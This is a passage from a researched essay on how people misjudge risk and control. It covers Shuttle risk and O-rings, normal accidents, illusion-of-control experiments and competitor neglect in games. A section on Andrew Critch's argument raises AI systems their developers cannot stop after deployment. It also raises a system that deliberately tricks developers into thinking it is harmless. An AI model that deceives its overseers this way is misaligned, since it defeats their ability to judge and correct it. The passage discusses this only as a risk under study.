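Even the engineers may have been much too hopeful. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to a newspaper report quoted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, NASA's analysts put it at one in nine for each of the first nine flights, one in ten for the next 16, and one in 90 by the end. (Benjamin and colleagues give their figure for the very first flight as one in 12.)

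These later figures could also be biased by hindsight, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built their model. By the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger. But a run of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about as likely at a risk of one in 100 per flight as it is at these much higher risks, so we cannot tell from the flight record up to Challenger whether the engineers were right. The case against their estimate depends on the faults that NASA discovered later.

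John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been "no way to know at the time". He was partly right, since nobody could have listed all the faults in 1981, but someone could have estimated the risk more closely by counting the failures of other rockets. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman thought one in 50 was a fair rate for mature designs. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so the chance of a booster failing on any flight would be about one in 25. Feynman allowed that special care might bring the rate for each booster below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000.

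Risk assessments remained too optimistic even after Challenger. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame this mainly on analysts who modelled faulty parts but left out human error. They reviewed more than 50 failures, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and traced most of them to human error. In 1999, for example, engineers lost a military satellite because someone had typed a zero instead of a one in an exponent and nobody caught it.

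### The O-rings

Challenger's boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, and NASA kept flying.

*JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including each of the last ten. NASA officials recorded why they accepted the damage. In one case, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, but a test had shown that a ring would still seal with three times as much missing, which officials called a safety factor of three.

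Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a bridge is supposed to carry a load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings weren't supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied so much from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out damage three times worse on the next one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People see a warning sign, decide it is tolerable, and come to treat it as normal when nothing bad follows. The next, slightly worse sign then looks like a small departure from normal. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules, and that each review had started from the previous review's decision. She rejected the popular explanation that the managers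 had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to their schedule.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it because the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight. They had too little evidence to persuade the managers. The commission later compared the temperatures of all the flights, including those with no damage to the rings. It found heat damage on all four of the flights launched below 66°F (19°C), but on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather. The engineers had most of this information but did not present it that way.

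Feynman found the same habit among the people responsible for the main engines. Under NASA's original rule, an engine part could fly for only half as long as two test samples had lasted. When turbine blades cracked after 1,375 seconds at full power, officials made 1,375 seconds the limit. Foam had also been falling off the fuel tank for years before it destroyed Columbia, and Johnson lists significant damage to the heat shield on at least nine earlier flights.

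Normalisation of deviance is easy to find after a disaster, because investigators look for warnings that people dismissed. Every complicated machine has faults that its operators live with, and most of these faults never cause an accident. For example, after NASA redesigned the booster joints, it saw leaks past the seals on four flights and lost none of them. The O-ring case is stronger than most because officials wrote down their reasons before each launch, and we can tell those reasons were bad without knowing the outcome. The officials could not explain the damage, and they treated each safe flight as if it were an explanation.

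### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose pessimistic theory Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, singled out systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, so people have little time to stop or improvise. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear reactors are both complex and tightly coupled.

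Perrow argued that these properties make opposite demands. Operators of a complex system need freedom to work out what is happening, but operators of a tightly coupled system need strict central rules because there is no time for discussion. No organisation can fully provide both, so some accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare. His main example was Three Mile Island, where the operators made matters worse by acting on what their instruments seemed to show. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

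Perrow's theory is hard to test, because it gives no date by which an accident must happen and no measure of complexity. It also explains fewer accidents than one might expect, since it does not cover those that could have been avoided with information somebody already had. Perrow himself did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers had known about the seals. The same is true of Fukushima, where the company had calculated the size of the wave.

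In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technologies with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found that these organisations could switch between Perrow's two styles. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship's aircraft had to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and his superiors commended him at a ceremony the next day.

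The NASA group that wrote the Shuttle's flight software did something similar. Feynman admired its work as much as he disliked the treatment of the boosters. A separate team looked for errors in each program as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously, even though it had not endangered a flight. But managers had already suggested cutting these tests because the tests found so few errors. Orr (2015) has since analyzed flight software errors that put crews' lives at risk.

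The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already done well, so they could not tell whether the habits they saw had caused the success. They could hardly tell whether the nuclear power station was a success at all. Forty years without a meltdown shows only that a reactor's yearly risk is probably below about 7.5%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to nuclear war. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers, by contrast, handle so many flights that bad habits would soon cause crashes.

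### What airlines can learn from

Flying has become far safer even though airliners are as complex as many of the systems Perrow worried about. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the risk of death per boarding fell nearly fortyfold, from one passenger death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix each hidden fault when it appears. A new airliner can make 40 flights in a couple of weeks, while the Shuttle needed ten years. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell during the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after major events such as the two accidents. Reactor operators would wait even longer to learn from core melts. With about 440 reactors in operation and one core melt every 5,000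 reactor-years, one would occur about every 11 years.

Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's had not heard about the incident. The American government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets any crew report a mistake to the whole industry.

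The nuclear industry missed a similar chance. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged the company to warn its customers, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got the warning. After the accident there, American power companies founded an institute to share such reports, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer.

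Sharing reports works best against accidents that need several separate failures. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, the first will fail 10,000 times for every accident, and the first two will fail together 100 times, so operators will have plenty of warnings. A flood that disables every safeguard at once may give no warning, and the event tree is also most likely to underestimate this kind of event.

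Even airlines can be slow to learn about a new design. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty software repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators calculated that without a fix the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the model for well over a year.

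A long period without accidents can also lead an organisation to spend less on looking for problems. Johnson found that accidents and periods of success had caused the budget of NASA's safety office in Houston to swing widely over the life of the Shuttle.

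## Laboratory studies of the sense of control, 1975 to 2021

Reactor operators and NASA's managers had some real control over their machines, so it is hard to tell how much they overestimated it. Psychologists avoid this difficulty by giving people a task whose outcome they cannot affect, such as a lottery, and asking how much control they have, so any answer above "none" is an overestimate.

People often behave as though they could influence things they cannot control. Clark and Wohl (2021) give the example of someone late for a meeting who repeatedly presses a lift's "door close" button despite knowing that it does not work. Pressing the button takes almost no effort, so doing it does not prove that the person expects it to work. Some of the best-known experiments have the same problem, because the experimenters recorded what people did and had to guess what those people believed.

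### Langer's lottery and card game

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the American psychologist Ellen Langer named the mistake and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. She thought people confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, players do better when they choose their own moves, practise, know the equipment and face a weak opponent. Langer predicted that adding these features to games of pure chance would make people overconfident, and she tested this in six experiments.

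In one of Ellen Langer's experiments, published in 1975, people bet on whether they would draw a higher card than their opponent. The opponent was working for Langer, and acted confidently with some players and nervously with others. People bet more when he acted nervously, although this had no effect on which card he drew.

In the most famous experiment, Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each, letting half of them choose a ticket and handing the others one. The prize was all the money collected, $53, so a ticket was worth $1 on average. Shortly before the draw, she asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. The workers who had chosen their tickets wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). Ten of the choosers and five of the others at first refused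 to sell.

The results of Langer's other four experiments also matched her predictions. In one, she compared lottery tickets with familiar and unfamiliar designs. In another, she compared players who had practised a new game of chance with players who had not. In a third, she asked lottery players at a racetrack about their confidence at different times. In the fourth, she gave some people a three-digit lottery number all at once and others one digit a day for three days, so that the second group would be more involved with the lottery.

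### A button and a green light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson measured people's beliefs about control more directly in 1979. On each turn, a student pressed a button or left it alone, then saw whether a green light came on. After a series of turns, the student estimated how much control the button had given over the light.

The right answer depends on the contingency between the button and the light. Contingency is the chance of the outcome after acting minus its chance after not acting, which *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* writes as:

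Δp = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

Suppose a student has 40 turns and presses on 20 of them. The light comes on after 15 of the presses, and also in 15 of the 20 turns when the student does nothing. The chance of light is 15/20, or 0.75, either way, so the contingency is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The student has no control, even though the results of the presses alone suggest a good deal of it. The table compares this case with two others.

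| | Light after 20 presses | Light in 20 turns without pressing | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent light, no control | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Rare light, no control | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Partial control | 15 | 5 | 0.5 |

Students who were not depressed thought they had some control over a light that came on often, even when their actions had no effect on it. They overestimated their control less when the light rarely came on. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in a wide variety of tasks. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* points out that people notice quite small differences in how much control they have. They misjudge it mainly when they have none and things are going well.

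One likely reason people overestimate their control is that they pay most attention to the times they acted and got what they wanted. They can also make their control harder to judge by acting too often. A student who wants the light on may press the button on 36 of the 40 turns. The light will then follow a press about 27 times, and the student will have only four turns from which to learn what happens without a press. Organisations are often in this position, since a company that takes a precaution every day never sees what would happen without it.

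Accidental patterns also mislead people about their control. If a light comes on three-quarters of the time whatever a student does, it will rarely come on exactly 15 times in both the 20 trials with a button press and the 20 without. About one student in ten would see it come on at least four more times after pressing than after not pressing. A student who then claimed some control would be describing those trials accurately, even though the button did nothing. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that people's mistaken claims of control followed accidental patterns of this kind, and that a simulated player that was merely sensitive to such patterns made similar mistakes. These patterns cannot explain the whole effect, because people feel more control over a light that comes on three-quarters of the time than over one that comes on a quarter of the time, and both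 lights produce equally large accidental patterns.

Early success has a similar effect. In 1975, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and arranged for some of them to be right more often at the start. Those people thought they were better at predicting tosses than people who started badly did. FORRT lists two 2022 replications of the paper, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*. One was successful, though the effect was smaller than expected, and the other had mixed results. The effect of early wins appeared in both.

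A false sense of control can also change what people do next. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports two experiments in which people felt more control over a light bulb the more often it lit up, although their actions did not affect it. Those who felt more control kept working at a task longer after the rewards began to shrink.

Alloy and Abramson's paper is best known for a different result, that depressed students judged their control accurately. This result has not held up well. In a thesis, Cobbs tested people with clinical depression and found them no more accurate than anyone else. In a 2022 study covered in Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Amelia Dev and colleagues gave a similar task to 246 people online and 134 students and found no link between depression and accuracy. A psychologist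 quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that Dev's team had repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results. The dispute has little bearing on the illusion of control itself, which neither side denies.

### Traders in the City of London

Students in laboratory studies have little reason to care about a green light, so the work of Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues is a useful contrast. They tested people whose pay depended on judging how much they could influence events and how much was chance. *Trading on illusions* (2003) reports their results for 107 people at four organisations. According to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment firm's website, these were London investment banks, and the participants were 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers.

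Each trader watched a line on a computer screen move up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The experimenters said that pressing the Z, X or C keys might affect the line, although the keys had no effect, and afterwards asked the traders how much influence they had had. A Bloomberg column quoted by Daily Speculations says that some traders realised they had had none, while others were convinced that they had been in full control.

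The traders who felt most in control of the line tended to earn less and get lower ratings from their managers. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues concluded that the illusion is harmful, at least in trading. But their evidence is a correlation. A trader who is poor at telling a pattern from noise would overestimate the effect of the keys and also make worse trades, even if feeling in control did not itself cost them money. The traders were also told that the keys might work, which encouraged them to look for an effect. The study still shows that some people with experience in a risky profession make this mistake.

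In *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking*, Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya (2016) found a similar pattern among amateurs who traded currencies from day to day with their own money. These traders took bigger risks after a success that was due to luck, as if they had learned that they were skilled. Ben-David and colleagues call the pattern "consistent with" misplaced belief in skill, which is fair because they had records of what the traders did but not of what they thought.

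### Do people overrate their control in general?

In 1996, Paul Presson and Victor Benassi combined the results of 53 experiments from 29 articles in a meta-analysis. A later review, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which psychologists regard as moderate to large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a condition meant to produce the illusion scores higher than about 73% of the people in the comparison condition.

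The average is less informative than it looks because experimenters measured the illusion in so many ways that, as the 2013 review concedes, they may have been studying different things. A high selling price for a lottery ticket and a high rating of one's control over a light, for example, may have different causes. The average will also be too high if researchers tended not to publish experiments that found no illusion.

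Most of the experiments were also limited because they gave people little or no control. When people have no control, any wrong answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is an overestimate, whether it comes from vanity or from guessing.

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) included tasks in which people had a great deal of control, and found that they underestimated it. The paper proposes that people have only a rough idea of how much control they have, so their estimates are too high when control is low and too low when it is high. For example, if people's estimates fall halfway between the truth and 50%, someone with no control will estimate 25%, and someone with 90% control will estimate 70%. An experimenter who tested only one of these situations would wrongly conclude that people generally err in that direction.

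Journals have retracted several other papers by the first author, Francesca Gino, over concerns about their data, so readers have good reason to ask about this one. Her co-author Don Moore told Many Co-Authors, a project that asks Gino's collaborators where their data came from, that Gino handled all the data files for the three studies and that he never had the raw data. He also reported that he had since directly replicated the second study and largely obtained the original results. The other co-author, Zachariah Sharek, has given no information about the paper.

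Moore's replication is reassuring, but it covers only one of the three studies, and he was testing his own theory. Cobbs's thesis is better support because it does not depend on Gino's data. Across its tasks, people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. Cobbs thought that people simply judged their control by how often they succeeded. The finding is probably correct, but the 2011 paper should not be the main reason for believing it.

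### Choosing a lottery ticket again

A more basic problem with Langer's lottery is that a worker who asked $8.67 for a ticket may not have thought it more likely to win. The tickets carried pictures of football players, so workers who chose their own may have picked a player they liked. They may also have imagined how annoyed they would be if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won.

Other researchers had already reported mixed results on choice. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that people who could choose in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. But the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four experiments that Anton Kühberger and colleagues ran in 1995 to replicate Langer's findings, and questions whether the illusion is as robust as she implied.

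*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the largest test. The researchers ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and registered their plans before collecting the data. They had expected to find that choice causes an illusion of control. In the first experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, the choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

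Klusowski and colleagues then tried a roulette wheel, odds that were hard to work out, and odds they didn't tell the players. Choice made no reliable difference in any of these, or when people picked one of several identical-looking chocolates and predicted how much they would enjoy it.

These measures might have been too insensitive to detect the illusion, so Klusowski and colleagues tested them in a lottery where choosing did help. When the six numbers had different chances of winning and players knew it, those who chose their number bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20. When all six numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

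Choice seemed to matter only when people had to state a percentage. In four experiments, people saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the chance that it was in their own box. In one experiment with three boxes, people who had chosen their box estimated 35.6% on average, and those who hadn't estimated 32.1%. At least three-quarters of the people in each experiment gave the correct odds, so the difference came from a minority.

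Choosing did not cause that minority's mistake. Suppose a quarter of people think the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance of holding the dollar and the others 25% each. If they can choose, they will take the middle box and report 50%. If the computer picks at random for them, they will report 50% a third of the time and 25% otherwise, which averages 33.3%. Everyone else says 33.3% in both cases. The average will then be 37.5% among choosers and 33.3% among the others, even though choosing changed nobody's opinion of any box.

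Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation in their last two experiments by asking some people for their estimates before they picked a box. People did not rate their favourite box more highly after choosing it, as they should have if choosing creates an illusion. A sizeable minority gave unequal estimates even before they chose, despite having read that all the boxes had the same chance.

Monson and colleagues repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who had been given one and 20.7% of those who answered beforehand. People who believed in things like horoscopes and unlucky numbers were more likely to give unequal odds, as were people with gambling problems.

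Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice. They note that competition, familiarity or active involvement might still produce an illusion of control, and few researchers have tested these features of Langer's theory with similar care. They also deliberately kept their prizes tiny, because earlier work suggested that the illusion appears more readily with 50 cents at stake than with five dollars. If that is right, people making important decisions may be less prone to the illusion than people in a laboratory.

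### Critch's argument about AI developers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the illusion of control could help cause a catastrophe. He wrote this argument in 2018 for a research agenda on the risk of human extinction from AI. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and Critch did not publish it until at least 2023.

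Critch is concerned about "prepotent" AI systems, which humanity could not stop from transforming the world once they were deployed, with effects at least as great as those of the industrial revolution. If no mature science exists for recognising a prepotent system in advance, its developers will have to rely on intuition. Critch cites Langer's paper and Presson and Benassi's 53 experiments as evidence that people intuitively overestimate their control. Developers may therefore release a prepotent system in the false belief that they can control it.

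Critch adds that developers who misjudge a system's power have probably misunderstood its aims too, so the system is highly likely to endanger human survival. One reader objected that developers can be wrong about a system's power without being wrong about its aims. Poor understanding could cause both mistakes, but it would not by itself make a dangerous aim highly likely.

Critch knew that many findings about bias had failed to replicate, and he tried to select ones that had held up. The claim that choice creates an illusion of control has not held up, but his argument does not depend on it. An engineer's choice of training data changes what the model does, unlike a choice of lottery number, which has no effect on the draw.

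People do not overrate their control in general, and Critch's argument does not require them to. He is worried about systems over which developers have very little control, and people tend to overrate their control in such cases. The finding of Gino and colleagues therefore does not undermine his argument. However, he cannot assume that developers of ordinary, controllable software also overrate their control, since they may well underrate it.

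In Alloy and Abramson's version of the illusion of control, people who have no control but usually get what they want believe that they have some. This version has held up best, and AI developers can easily end up in a similar situation. Suppose they add a safety instruction to a model, and it behaves well in 98 of 100 tests. They may credit the instruction, but if the model would have behaved well in 98 tests without it, the instruction had no effect on the pass rate. Developers can check this by running another 100 tests without the instruction, whereas a reactor operator cannot safely switch off the cooling to test its effect.

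The experiments match Critch's scenario less well in another respect, because the button never worked, while developers usually do have real control of a model during testing. Critch fears that a system will turn out to be uncontrollable once it is released. Developers who expected their control to last would be extending a true observation too far, which is a different mistake from seeing control where there never was any. Alloy and Abramson's task does not test for this mistake, because the button's effectiveness did not change during the task.

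Critch also considers a system that deliberately tricks its developers into thinking it is harmless. The developers could then weigh the evidence perfectly and still be wrong, because the system would have arranged the evidence. Correcting their illusion of control would not solve this problem.

How far AI developers share the bias is also uncertain. Most participants were students or online volunteers who worked alone for a few minutes with almost nothing at stake, whereas developers work in teams for months and can run thousands of tests. The traders are the closest comparison, but they differed widely, and some saw at once that the keys did nothing. None of these studies can be used to estimate the probability that a company will release a system it cannot control.

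The experiments give Critch good reason to distrust a developer's feeling of being in control, especially after a long run of good results. His premise that developers will have only that feeling to go on is more doubtful.

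## Experiments on misjudging competitors, 1995 to 2011

Chance decided the outcome of Langer's lottery, but people who compete with others have to judge what their rivals will do. From the 1990s, economists and psychologists used games to compare these judgements with what the rivals actually did.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel asked people in groups of 15 to 18 to each write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, then about $13.

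The best number depends on how far the other players think ahead. Someone who expects them to choose at random will predict an average of 50 and write 33. Someone who expects the others to write 33 will write 22, someone who expects 22 will write 15, and so on down to 0. Zero is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that if everybody chose it, nobody could do better by choosing another number.

In the first round, the 67 people who played this version wrote 36.7 on average, and nobody wrote 0. Nearly half wrote a number close to 33 or 22. About one in ten wrote a number above 67, although two-thirds of the average can never be that high.

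The best choice was about 25. A player who worked out the equilibrium and wrote 0 would have lost because she overestimated the other players.

The same groups played three more rounds, and after each one they saw all the numbers. Their choices fell from round to round, but in the last round only one person wrote a number below 1. Nagel found no sign that most players had learned to think further ahead. They typically reasoned about two steps ahead each time, starting from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

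### The cognitive hierarchy model

The number a player chooses does not show whether she could reason no further or expected her rivals to stop reasoning. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes that each player reasons through a limited number of steps and believes that everyone else reasons through fewer.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who take no steps of reasoning choose at random. Players who take one step believe that everyone else chooses at random, and choose the best reply to that. Players who take two steps believe that the others are a mixture of zero-step and one-step players. In general, players who take k steps know the relative numbers of players taking 0 to k − 1 steps, but overlook any others who take k or more.

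The Poisson formula used earlier for core melts also gives the share of players who take each number of steps, with τ, the average number of steps, replacing the expected number of melts. When τ is 1.5, three players take one step for every two who take none. A two-step player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and writes two-thirds of that. The table shows these calculations for the guessing game.

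| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Number they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The true average in this example is about 33.5, so the best number is 22.3. Everybody who thinks at all expects too high an average, because they underestimate how many steps the others think. The error shrinks quickly, from 16.5 for one-step players to less than 1 for four-step players, because few people think four or more steps and those are the only ones that four-step players overlook.

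Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps of reasoning players take in their cognitive hierarchy model, from 24 sets of results from guessing games and got a median of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 also fitted nearly 100 other games reasonably well. These fits are only indirect evidence that people underrate their opponents, because the model assumes that they do. A version in which players allowed for others as thoughtful as themselves fitted five sets of results less well, which is better evidence. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports that players underrated each other in some games in experiments designed to test the assumption.

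The model predicts poorly when only two people play the guessing game. The lower number then always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The model predicts that everyone who reasons at least one step, or 78% of players at τ = 1.5, will choose 0, but far fewer do. Some people evidently miss a best choice that does not depend on their opponent, so not every high guess in the larger game can be a sign of underrating others.

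### Entering a crowded market

People sometimes judge their rivals very well. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is usually very close to the number the market can hold, even when the players are new to the game and cannot talk to each other.

All the entrants in that game do equally well, but in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) each entrant's profit depended on rank. Players started each round with $10 and were told whether the market had two, four, six or eight places. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. The best-ranked entrants filled the places and shared $50, while the remaining entrants each lost $10. With four places, the winners received $20, $15, $10 and $5.

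The experimenters ranked players at random in half the rounds and by skill in the other half. They measured skill with puzzles in two of the eight sessions and with a quiz on sport and current events in the rest. Players made 24 decisions before learning their ranks at the end.

Once the places are full, each extra entrant reduces the group's total profit by $10. With four places, four entrants make $50 in total, nine break even as a group, and twelve lose $30 in total. More players entered when skill rather than chance decided the ranking, and the entrants' profits were lower.

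Camerer and Lovallo also asked the players to forecast the number of entrants in each round. Many players entered although they expected the average entrant to lose money, apparently because they thought they would beat the average. The forecasts therefore suggest that the players had not simply failed to expect so many rivals.

In four of the sessions, people had volunteered after hearing that their earnings would depend on skill, and excess entry was worse in these sessions than in the others. Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake reference group neglect, meaning that people compared themselves with the wrong group. Someone who knows a lot about sport may be right to think she would beat most students at her university, but she makes this mistake if she enters a sports quiz for money on that basis, because the quiz attracts other people who know a lot about sport.

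This well-known result may not be robust. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, noticed that six of the original eight sessions had only male players. They repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill led to more entry. Volunteers who knew that skill mattered entered less often than other players, not more, mainly because the women in those sessions stayed out more often. That was a sensible choice, since they did worse than the men on the quiz. In a second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, neither skill nor volunteering affected entry.

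Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry without appealing to overconfidence. They think people like to take uncertain bets on subjects they feel they know about, even when they judge their chances realistically. Their experiment supported this, although they too found reference group neglect.

### Competitor neglect and easy markets

Reference group neglect is a form of competitor neglect, the tendency to judge one's chances by one's own strengths while giving too little weight to those of rivals. *Overconfidence*, an online chapter on the subject, describes a 2007 study by Don Moore and others, who found that entrepreneurs showed this tendency when deciding whether to enter an industry. Too many people entered when the industry looked easy, but too few entered when it looked hard.

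Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) show in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* how much misjudging competitors can cost. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let each person choose which quiz to compete on for a prize. People who ranked higher among those who chose the same quiz had a better chance of winning. One quiz offered a $90 prize and the other $45, and for half the participants the hard quiz offered the larger prize.

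Two-thirds of the participants chose the easy quiz, almost regardless of which quiz had the larger prize. Competing on the easy quiz was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for the hard quiz. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have had better prospects on the hard one.

On average, participants expected 59% of people to choose the easy quiz, not far below the true figure of 67%. In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues asked half the participants to estimate everybody's scores and choices before choosing for themselves. Of these, 65% chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of those who chose first. So "neglect" may be the wrong word, because participants thought about the competition and still believed they would do better.

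Cain and colleagues also looked at 118 American industries and found that new firms entered at higher rates where people thought success would be easier. This finding fits the experiments, but a high rate of entry does not prove that too many firms entered.

Many entrepreneurs are nevertheless confident in difficult industries. In one survey of nearly 3,000 of them, a third put their chance of success at 100%. Cain and colleagues think this is because people choose where to compete. If most people think they would be bad at running a magnesium mine, the few who open one will be those who think they would be good at it. Some of them will be right, but a group selected for confidence will also include many who overrate themselves, much as the option that looks best to a planner tends to be overrated.

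### Moore and Healy's explanation

People think they are better than others at tasks they find easy and worse at tasks they find hard. Moore and Healy showed in 2008 that people could reach both conclusions through sensible reasoning, without vanity or discouragement, if they know a fair amount about their own performance and less about everyone else's.

In their model, a person's quiz score is the sum of how easy the quiz is, which affects everybody, and her own skill and luck. After the quiz, she has an impression of how she did that is right on average but not exact. To estimate her own score, she should start from the score she expected beforehand and move most of the way towards her impression. To estimate someone else's score, she should move in the same direction but less far, because her result might be due to skill or luck that the other person does not share.

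Take a quiz with ten questions on which she expected everybody, including herself, to score 5. She gives her own result a weight of 0.8 when she estimates her own score and 0.5 when she estimates other people's:

Own score = 5 + 0.8 × (impression − 5)

Others' score = 5 + 0.5 × (impression − 5)

(These would be the correct weights if differences between quizzes accounted for half the variance in her impressions, differences in skill and luck for three-tenths, and errors in the impressions for the remaining two-tenths. Only the first half tells her anything about other people.)

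Now suppose her impression is accurate and everybody else gets the same score as she does.

| Quiz | True score, hers and others' | Her guess for herself | Her guess for others | Where she thinks she stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 ahead |
| Hard | 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 behind |

On the easy quiz she underestimates her own score by 0.8 and everyone else's by 2, so she overplaces herself. On the hard quiz she overestimates her own score but overestimates everyone else's by more, so she underplaces herself. Her reasoning is sound, and her errors would cancel out if she took quizzes of every difficulty. But a researcher who gave her only easy quizzes would conclude that she thinks too highly of herself.

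Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes. Beforehand, the students expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for another student picked at random. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, their shorter paper on the same experiment, gives the average scores and the guesses that students made right after each quiz.

| Quiz | True score | Guess for self | Guess for another student |
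|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The results follow the predicted pattern. The students did not get better at it over the 18 quizzes, even though they saw the correct scores after each one. The model also predicts this lack of improvement, since people who already reason well have little to learn from feedback about earlier quizzes.

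The model does not explain the students' overprecision. The ranges they were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time. It also does not explain why people place themselves further above or below others when researchers ask for a direct comparison than when they ask for the two scores separately. Moore and Healy do not claim that people calculate as the formulas do. Their predictions require only that people's guesses fall somewhere between what they expected and what they saw.

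It also assumes that people start out expecting to do about as well as everyone else. The students in the quiz experiments did, but the people who played war games started out expecting to do better than others.

### Expectations and attacks in a wargame

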